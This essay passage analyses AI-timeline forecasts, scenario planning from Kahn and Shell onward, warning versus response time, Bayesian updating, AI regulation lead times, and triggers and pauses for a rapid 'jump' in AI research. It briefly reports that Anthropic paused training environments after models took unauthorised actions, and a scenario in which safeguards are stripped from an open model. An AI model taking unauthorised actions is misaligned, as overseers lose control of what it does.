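The AI Futures Project publishes new forecasts every few months and explains the changes, so its record is a good test of stability. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 12 February 2026), the group found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Results on a programming test, for example, were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion.

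AI 2027 placed the takeoff during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting later and taking about 18 months instead of 12. In July, after more data had come in, the authors put the pace nearer 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives a takeoff from about August 2027 to late 2028.

The 65% figure depended on how the group averaged its results. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. An error in one of the original graphs also affected the comparison. Progress on time horizons had almost exactly matched a typical run of the 2025 model, but it was only 66% as fast as the curve the group had mistakenly published.

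The group also forecasts when AI will reach particular milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. These definitions differ from those in the 2025 takeoff forecast, so the table leaves out the 2025 dates.

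| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder (median) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder (median) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster than expected |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated coder (median) | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' speed-up and on revenue |
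| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | Less than 50% before 2029 | |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The April change came partly from data and partly from judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that both forecasters shortened their estimate of how quickly time horizons were doubling, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the milestone forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change.

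In August the group said its forecasts were only slightly earlier, but Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved about seven months earlier in just over four months. The 80% ranges were much wider than the changes. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

By then the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other methods and found it somewhat encouraging that all three gave similar dates.

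In February, Lifland and colleagues judged AI's contribution to research to be behind the scenario's schedule, but in November they calculated that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of it. They estimated from METR's assessment that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. They also estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

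### How much do the guesses matter?

One objection to such forecasts is that many of their inputs are guesses, which the models turn into precise-looking dates. For example, the simplest of the group's August methods uses only three numbers: how much AI speeds up programmers now (Kokotajlo estimated 2 times), how long the extra speed takes to double (5 months), and how large the speed-up must be before AI counts as an automated coder (20 times). On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's speed without AI, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

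The table changes one of the three numbers at a time. All the alternatives come from the same update.

| Assumption | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three estimates | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up is 4 times, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Current speed-up is 1.04 times, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
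| The milestone requires a speed-up of 32 times | September 2028 |

Disagreement about how useful AI is to programmers today can alone move the forecast date by more than two and a half years. The takeoff forecast is even less stable, because nobody can measure how long people would need to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to full superintelligence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept the premise of this objection. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast, saying that it relies substantially on intuition and is highly uncertain. They argued that intuition is unavoidable because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". They are right that declining to build a model doesn't remove the guesswork. Someone who expects the next ten years to resemble the last ten is also guessing, usually without stating the numbers. But their reply supports making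 a forecast more than trusting its median, and the wide ranges represent their knowledge better than the median does.

For the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave median dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from their existing model, after they had discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. This is a weakness because the model had given the remaining futures a very low probability, and they could not say with confidence why it had been wrong. They also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

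The forecasters' agreement in November is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them were reacting to the same report. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He, Christiano and the AI Futures Project all cited METR's assessment. If METR has overestimated AI's part in Anthropic's acceleration, all of them have moved their forecasts too far.

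Mowshowitz thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but that some people overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He also argues that forecasters should have changed their estimates much earlier, without waiting for METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. If he is right, some of the sudden change in forecasts in November came more from how forecasters treated the evidence than from any sudden change in AI.

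Forecasts of how long the takeoff would last have changed much less than forecasts of when it would start. The 2025 takeoff forecast had a median of about a year from superhuman coding to superintelligence. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median from full coding automation to superintelligence was still about one year, and Lifland's was about two. In August, the group changed its model to account for the training needed to put software improvements to use, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

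The estimates of duration have stayed steady, but they could still be wrong. Forecasters keep changing their dates for when AI will automate research because each new model gives them some evidence about it. No company has yet fully automated its research, so nobody has been able to check the estimate of one to two years against how quickly progress goes afterwards.

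## Can scenario planning keep pace with a jump of a year or less?

Planners could write or revise a set of scenarios several times during a twelve-month jump, but governments and large companies usually need more than a year to act on them. Scenario planning can keep pace only if the work starts before the jump, or if the planned response takes months instead of years.

Scenario planning means writing several distinct accounts of the future and testing decisions against each. In probabilistic scenario analysis, planners also give each scenario a probability and revise it as evidence arrives. The objection that planning is too slow applies both to revising the probabilities and to acting on them, which take very different amounts of time.

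### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn and his colleagues developed scenarios as a planning tool in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), they wrote out different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to show the air force that the outcome could depend heavily on the sequence of events.

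Kahn (1967) argued in *The Use of Scenarios* that scenarios make analysts work through details they could skip in an abstract discussion, and that they bring out the points where a decision changes what happens next. They can also serve as invented case histories when there are few real ones, as with an intelligence explosion. Kahn did not treat scenarios as predictions, and he advised planners to look beyond the most probable events because most observers would have found much of history implausible beforehand.

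The oil company Shell adapted the method for business. Its planners learned by trial and error, as Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes. Pierre Wack, who led much of the work, reports these main steps:

1. The planners combined the obvious uncertainties. In France, two levels of natural gas supply and two possible government policies on oil gave four scenarios, which were too simple to help managers decide anything.
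2. They separated what events had already settled from what was still uncertain. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. The flood has not reached the cities downstream, but anyone who knows about the rain can tell roughly when it will arrive at each of them.
3. They worked out what each party wanted. No major oil exporter had both large reserves and the ability to spend much more income usefully, so none had both the means and the motive to raise output as far as the usual forecasts assumed.
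4. They attacked what managers believed. One scenario kept oil plentiful, but only through three near-miracles: huge discoveries in every region at once, exporters happy to exhaust their reserves, and no war or accident that interrupted supply.
5. Shell asked its main operating companies to test their strategies against two scenarios of disruption and one in which the world muddled through.

Wack's team presented its crisis scenarios to top management in September 1972. The scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, when the oil exporters planned to renegotiate a price agreement. It came in October 1973, thirteen months after the presentation.

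Shell therefore had the right scenario and more than a year to use it. Yet in the months after the presentation, no more than a third of its critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Some managers became convinced only when the embargo began. Shell also warned the governments of the main oil-importing countries, and Wack's team concluded from those talks that governments would react only after the event.

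Later scenarios had the same difficulty. The management magazine strategy+business suggests that Shell's scenarios might have saved it from some very costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s, and from its 1995 plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage platform. The magazine adds that most companies struggle to turn scenarios into decisions.

The table lists some known durations. It draws on Wack, on *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), and on *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005). It also includes the workshop on automated AI research held by Georgetown University's CSET.

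| Exercise | Time |
|---|---|
| Shell: from the first long-term studies to the first formal scenarios (1965 to November 1971) | About 6 years |
| Shell: from the first formal scenarios to the crisis scenarios of September 1972 | 10 months |
| Shell: a new head of scenarios interviews more than 100 executives | 6 months |
| Shell: usual interval between global scenarios | 3 years |
| CSET: from the workshop to the published report (July 2025 to January 2026) | 6 months |

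Shell's planners produced 34 rounds of scenarios, including smaller updates, between late 1971 and 2013, or about one every 15 months. At that rate, a twelve-month jump could begin and end between two rounds. But Shell saw no need to hurry, and it eventually dropped its fixed schedule and began revising scenarios whenever it needed to.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Planners have argued for half a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers associate probabilities with the American approach that began with Kahn, but Kahn himself saw no value in them. According to Millett, two of Kahn's RAND colleagues, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised the more mathematical branch of scenario planning. Wack refused to use probabilities at Shell, and his successors spread that view through the consulting industry.

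Millett sets out the objections to assigning probabilities to scenarios. Managers treat the most probable scenario as a forecast and neglect the rest, although the least likely one may be the most dangerous. Giving a number also implies more precision than anyone has. Teams rarely agree on how probable the scenarios are, even when they agree on which are plausible.

Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also mathematically difficult, because they add up to 100% only if the scenarios cover every possibility and do not overlap. A planner who gives three scenarios 50%, 30% and 20% has assigned no probability to a future that nobody imagined. Adding a fourth category called "something else" makes the sum correct but gives managers nothing to prepare for.

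Millett, who worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of which used probabilities, thinks managers who claim to treat all scenarios equally rarely do. They drift towards the scenarios that suit their company's culture and hopes. Having to state a probability makes them explain their judgement and consider likely futures they dislike. It also gives them a specific estimate to revise when the evidence changes.

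Scenario planning can be laborious. Millett's team at the research institute Battelle described the future with up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes. Experts gave every outcome a starting probability, then judged how much it would raise or lower the probability of each outcome of the other factors. A program used these judgements to work out which outcomes occurred together and counted the most frequent combinations. With 24 factors and three outcomes each, the experts would have to make 4,968 such judgements, which would take about 83 hours at a minute each.

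Millett answers the question in the title with "Yes, when...", and one of the conditions is enough time. A jump might not leave enough, at least for a team starting from nothing.

Scoblic (2020), writing with the psychologist Philip Tetlock in *A Better Crystal Ball*, proposed that governments combine scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write that planners believe there are too many possible futures to judge by anything except plausibility, whereas forecasters believe they can calculate odds. They argue that each method has strengths the other lacks.

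*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, turns this into a procedure for RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Planners write scenarios, break them down into driving forces and observable signals, and turn the signals into questions with definite answers. Forecasters assign a probability to each possible answer. The planners use these probabilities to update the scenarios, and rethink the scenarios when an answer is unexpected.

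For a jump, one question might be whether METR's measured doubling time for AI time horizons will fall below two months by July 2027. Such a question avoids the problem of the incomplete list because the answer must be yes or no. However, the procedure is poorly suited to fast events because its last step, briefing policymakers, follows their normal planning cycle, and a whole jump could happen within an annual cycle.

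### Scenarios about AI

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. The think tank built them by asking whether AI-automated research leads quickly to general-purpose agents or levels off, and whether a single developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings, so policymakers can test a policy against ten outcomes.

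In the scenario called "Plateau", a shortage of good data holds AI back, and progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. Progress actually sped up during 2026, so the scenario is already out of date, although a plateau could still come later. Even with slow progress, governments respond too late in one of its endings. In December 2027, a group of researchers strips the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The main governments ban the open release of such models the next year, when nobody can take back the copies already downloaded.

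In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project instead uses scenarios to test a single plan. It asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better, and to check at each step what happens next and whether everyone is still following their own interests. If the story won't work, the proposal probably has a flaw.

The group found such a flaw in its own plan. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. While writing this out, the group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. It then added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. Writing the scenario also changed the group's real-world priorities.

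The abstract plan for a pause left out the lead time. If a pause depends on equipment that takes years to develop, someone has to start that work years before the crisis, even if the pause sounds like something two leaders could agree on in a week. Scenario scrutiny exposes such gaps with little work, since even a one-page story can be enough.

Scenario writing also has drawbacks, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges. People tend to think an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail, so writing a scenario can make its writers overconfident. A story also follows one path, and the group finds it awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalises advanced AI. The group therefore recommends writing many scenarios and choosing policies that would work in most of them. Writing many scenarios takes more time, but planners can do most of the writing before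 any jump.

### Is there enough warning?

Planning helps with a jump only if the response time is shorter than the warning time. Warning time runs from the first recognisable sign to the point after which a response no longer works. Response time is the time needed to detect the change, analyse it, decide what to do and do it. In Wack's example, a family that needs three days to move its belongings can escape a flood if it lives five days downstream of the rain, but not if it lives two days downstream. Knowing the river better would help the second family only if it could also pack faster or hear about the rain sooner.

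The table applies this test to an invented jump that lasts twelve months. The first recognisable sign appears at the end of month 1, and a response no longer works after month 10, so the warning time is nine months. The durations are illustrative, but three months for detection is close to the eleven weeks METR spent assessing Anthropic.

| Months needed | New law, no scenarios | New law, scenarios written beforehand | Emergency order, scenarios and monthly data |
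|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Analysis | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Execution | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Response time | 19 | 15 | 6 |
| Compared with nine months' warning | 10 months late | 6 months late | 3 months to spare |

In this example, the scenarios save four months, mostly in analysis, but the law still comes too late. The emergency order comes in time mainly because it is quicker to decide on and carry out.

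The result changes if the first sign appears during the build-up. If people could recognise it seven months before the jump begins, they would have 17 months of warning, and the law would be in time with scenarios but not without them. On these numbers, scenarios change the outcome only when the warning time is between 15 and 19 months.

Responding faster can make mistakes easier to miss. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of a series of RAND exercises in which participants acted out a US government response to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. Some participants thought the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage, so they favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's traditional processes. Those processes are slow partly because they let other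 people find mistakes.

### How long have AI rules taken?

The lead times of recent AI rules range from a few months to more than four years. The table shows the time until the main duties apply, measured from both the formal proposal and signature.

| Measure | Proposed | Signed | Applies from | Proposal to effect | Signature to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months | 14 months |
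| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 12 months |
| White House accord: safety teams and outside auditors | | September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | | 3 months |
| White House accord: minimum standards for internal controls | | September 2026 | 31 January 2027 | | 4 months |

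The European figure partly reflects a law that covers far more than the most advanced models. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and they took effect 32 months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Those 32 months are a better guide to how quickly the EU can respond to a surprise, but they are still far longer than a jump of a year or less.

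California's law took effect twelve months after it was proposed, but legislators had already debated an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counted from that bill's introduction in February 2024, the process took 23 months. Even at the twelve-month pace, a law proposed at the start of a twelve-month jump would not take effect until the jump was ending.

The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The deadlines are short because the companies agreed to them and the first steps are modest. A company can hire an auditor in three months without completing an audit. Neither deadline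 had passed by early December, so the accord shows how quickly a government can set deadlines, but not yet whether companies will meet them.

Existing laws can get information to governments much faster than legislators can pass new ones. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York will require large developers to disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. But CSET pointed out in January 2026 that California's law and the EU's code of practice did little to reveal how far AI had automated AI research. A government could therefore learn of a serious accident within days but find out only months later that the pace of research had tripled.

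### How quickly should probabilities change?

Even a planner who reasons perfectly may need months to become confident that a jump has begun. Bayes' rule gives the correct amount by which to revise the probability of a jump after each new signal. The planner converts the probability into odds, then multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the signal is if a jump is under way than if it is not.

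Suppose a planner starts with a 10% probability of a jump, which is odds of 1 to 9. A signal that is three times as likely if a jump is coming as if one isn't raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%. If such signals arrive once a quarter, it takes half a year to go from 10% to 50%.

| Strength of each signal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
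|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times likelier under a jump | 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| 3 times likelier | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 times likelier | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

With signals of medium strength, the planner's estimate reaches 90% after a year, by which time a twelve-month jump is over. Monthly signals of the same strength would bring the estimate to 50% in two months and 90% in four. A single very strong signal would raise it more than two medium ones. Planners can therefore gain time through more frequent data or better tests, without reasoning any faster.

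Half a year is also optimistic, because the signals may not appear on schedule. Suppose a signal shows up in 60% of quarters during a jump and in 20% of quarters otherwise. Seeing it in a given quarter triples the odds that a jump is under way, and not seeing it halves them. Even during a jump, the chance of seeing the signal in both of the first two quarters is 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the planner's estimate of the probability of a jump is 14% or lower after half a year.

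Signals also often overlap. If two reports rely on much of the same data, then once the planner knows about the first, the second might be only 1.5 times as likely with a jump as without one, and the estimate rises to 33% instead of 50%. Several of the forecast revisions of November 2026 overlap in this way because they rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic.

A planner doesn't always need to wait until a jump is 50% likely, however. A precaution is worth its cost if the probability of a jump, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, is greater than that cost. That loss must be more than ten times the cost if the probability is 10%, four times if it is 25%, and twice if it is 50%. Slow updating therefore mainly delays expensive or disruptive measures, such as ordering companies to stop training AI models. Cheap measures may already be worthwhile at 10%.

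### Could early evidence settle the dispute?

The calculation assumes that people agree on how strong each signal is, but participants at CSET's July 2025 workshop did not. They came from the leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and spent a day and a half discussing how far AI would automate its own development. Those with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in some important areas.

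Each group could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. AI models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon improve. AI was also taking over a growing share of research tasks. Those expecting fast progress could see this as the start of a compounding process. Those expecting slow progress could reply that AI first takes over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so fast progress on them only means it reaches the next obstacle sooner.

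The sceptics think that growing automation is about as likely without a jump as with one. If a signal is only 1.1 times as likely with a jump as without one, then by Bayes' rule four independent signals of that strength raise a 10% probability of a jump to just 14%. Two careful people who judge the signals' strength differently can therefore disagree more after a year of watching the same data.

CSET concluded that new data might not resolve the disagreement, and that it could be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. It divides research work into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of research. The clearest evidence may come last, because AI has to master the top levels before it can fully automate research, and there may be little sign of progress on them until shortly before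 that happens. CSET suggests watching how quickly AI moves from one level to the next, which might help estimate when it will reach the top.

In January 2026 CSET knew of no standard tests for the top two rungs. Newer tests of research judgement, such as TasteVal, have begun to fill the gap for ideas. Information from inside companies may lag behind events. Hiring patterns, for example, may change only after AI has displaced human researchers.

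The workshop took place before the acceleration of 2026, and evidence has since changed some minds, as the November forecasts show. This weakens the idea that the two sides can explain away anything. But the most persuasive evidence came from a single company and is heavily redacted, and some people, such as Erdil, are still sceptical.

CSET's participants didn't settle their disagreements, but they broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that it justified preparing immediately.

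### Why planning can still help

Speed matters less for work that planners finish before the jump. During the build-up, when a six-month delay does little harm, they can write the scenarios, identify who would have to act, and work out what is missing, such as verification technology. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that participants in another of RAND's AGI exercises gave high priority to having a detailed response plan before the crisis. They also wanted stronger critical infrastructure and a way to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks rapidly.

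Scenarios can be useful even if they get the date wrong. Shell expected the oil shock about two years later than it came. In 1973 its planners stopped trying to predict the date and asked managers to prepare for a shock before, during or after an economic downturn. They also wrote two scenarios in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

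AI planners could test a policy against a jump in 2027, 2032 and 2042. The case for a measure that would be useful in 2027 and cheap to maintain until 2042 doesn't depend on which forecast is correct. Such testing is useful because forecasts can move by years within months. It helps less with measures that are expensive to maintain, such as keeping a large emergency staff ready for a decade.

A post called *Scenario planning* describes two further ways scenarios can prepare people. If planners have chosen good early indicators, people can recognise which scenario they are in and act quickly. People can also plan for features common to every scenario, even if they don't know which one is coming. For example, both a rapid jump and a long build-up would probably bring more AI-assisted hacking, so better computer security is useful in either case.

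AI could also speed up the revisions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews eleven analyses by Metaculus along with other research. In one experiment with 991 people, those who used an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, forecast 24% to 28% more accurately. Up to May 2026, Metaculus's best human forecasters had beaten AI systems in every direct comparison, but the systems were improving steadily. Simple extrapolations suggest they will match top human forecasters around November 2026 on one benchmark and June 2027 on another.

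AI forecasts are cheap too. The most successful entrants in a Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, planners could update 500 forecasts daily instead of quarterly for about $21,000 a month, less than many organisations would pay for one workshop. However, nobody can check whether AI is good at predicting an intelligence explosion until one has happened or failed to happen. Daily updates also add little if the underlying data still arrive once a quarter.

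AI also does little to speed up the slowest steps, which are making the decision and carrying it out. In the illustration above, these take 11 months for the government that wrote its scenarios beforehand. If AI cut that government's detection time to one month and its analysis to a day, its total response time would fall from 15 months to about 12, still three months too long.

The case for scenario planning depends most on whether a response can still work after the jump has begun. Shell gained much of its advantage after the embargo started, because its national companies already understood what was happening and could each adjust without waiting for instructions from headquarters. They had years to adapt to expensive oil.

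Some effects of an intelligence explosion could allow similar adjustment. CSET notes that AI able to automate its own research might still need data and trial and error before it had large effects elsewhere, which could give governments extra time. Prepared institutions could use that time to deal with job losses or new kinds of cyberattack, even if they had missed the start of the jump. But if the danger is losing control of the AI systems themselves, late adjustment may be impossible, and a scenario is of little use if its readers believe it only once the jump begins.

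## What can be decided in advance to save time?

Before a jump begins, governments and companies can agree how they will respond to a particular measurement, arrange to get that measurement sooner, or slow AI development so that their response comes in time. The first two require little sacrifice. The slowdowns that companies have adopted so far would provide days or weeks of extra time.

### Triggers

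A trigger is a measurable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a prepared action. It saves time on analysis and decision because people have already argued about what the measurement means and what to do about it. In the last section's example, a government with ready-made scenarios needed 15 months to pass and carry out a new law, including six for analysis and decision. If it had already passed a law that took effect on a trigger, it would need nine months, exactly the warning time it had.

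The trigger also has to go off early enough. Suppose a government wants a response in place before AI progress is four times as fast as today, and the response takes six months to set up. If the pace doubles every year, the trigger can be 2.8 times today's pace. If the pace doubles every six months, the trigger has to be twice today's pace. If it doubles every three months, the government has to start now.

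A number alone isn't enough. Anthropic has argued that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates (The Executive Brief, *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*). Companies have sometimes met the first two requirements. OpenAI paused some work in August 2026 after it found that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic paused some training environments after its models took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

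In both cases the company itself was the judge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

The closest thing to a trigger for a jump is a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to build models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

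- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate. It compares the rate both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
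- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that time.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the company's position changed over two weeks, mostly through its filings to go public.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
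|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had already missed one in this way, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

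Outsiders could see little follow-up. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and produce risk reports with outside review. These measures could make fast progress safer, but none of them slows it down. Anthropic also lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

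The wording left a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic had to decide which measure of capability to use, how much progress there would have been without AI, and how much of a doubling had to come from automation to count as "substantially" due to it. METR's wide range of estimates showed that the choice of method could determine whether Anthropic had met the threshold. METR had already judged that Anthropic might have crossed it by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this view. The announcement came almost four months after that date, about a third of the length of a twelve-month jump.

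The words "or expect" allow the trigger to take effect sooner. Test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders can check a measured acceleration more easily than a forecast one, and Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models. The filing didn't include the models' names, the expected acceleration or the date.

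A more precise trigger could require the company to stop using new models for research within 30 days if the yearly gain on a named index, measured by a published method, is more than twice the gain from 2024 to 2025. The company could resume only when an outside auditor agrees. People could still dispute whether double is the right threshold, but not whether the company had passed it or what it then had to do.

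### Getting information sooner

Triggers depend on data held mostly by AI companies. In GovAI's summary of their September paper, Chan and colleagues ask governments to require reports on four things: how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing, how companies divide their research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. The last relates to CSET's concern that the clearest sign of full automation may come only when AI starts to set the direction of research. A company would know this had happened well before any public test showed it.

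Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times would add a direct measure of the feedback loop, but its value depends on when the reports arrive. Suppose each generation doubles AI's efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. The generations then last 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 and 1 months, and the sixth, when progress is almost six times as fast as at first, begins in month 17. If companies report each generation's length when it ends, a regulator learns of the second consecutive drop after 13.1 months, three and a half months before the sixth generation begins. If they report the planned length when each generation starts, the regulator learns of it after 10.2 months and has more than six months left. An emergency order that takes six months to prepare and carry out would be in time only if companies reported at the start.

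Companies would need a common definition of the AI improvements they report, because an AI agent can rewrite its own tools in minutes while a large training run takes months. Reports that mixed the two would not be useful.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can check such reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations, which let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Evaluators who are already inside a company don't have to start from scratch each time, so they could plausibly update their estimates every month. This saves time only if someone who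 can act on the results sees them promptly and with the important parts included.

### Why would a six-week delay buy only two or three days?

A third approach is to slow AI development itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers in one country or worldwide build AI above a given level of capability. The phrase comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

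On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident prompted the delay, which was meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).

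The AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Starting one training run six weeks late delays AI by only two to three days in reaching a level that depends on all of Anthropic's research. That research continues during the six weeks with the help of the company's existing models, and loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided.

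A simplified calculation gives a similar result. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the current one does, the work done during the 42-day delay would have taken only 42/g days with the new model. The delay therefore sets research back by 42 × (1 − 1/g) days.

| How much faster research would be with the new model | Later progress slips by |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2.4 days |
| 25% | 8.4 days |
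| 100% | 21 days |
| All research stops during the delay | 42 days |

The same delay would slow research more later, when each new model adds more to the speed of research. The calculation leaves out the chips that the delay frees for experiments, which would make the slowdown smaller still. It also leaves out the benefit Amodei wanted, which is that Anthropic gets six more weeks to secure this model, however little the delay slows research overall.

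### Waiting periods and pauses

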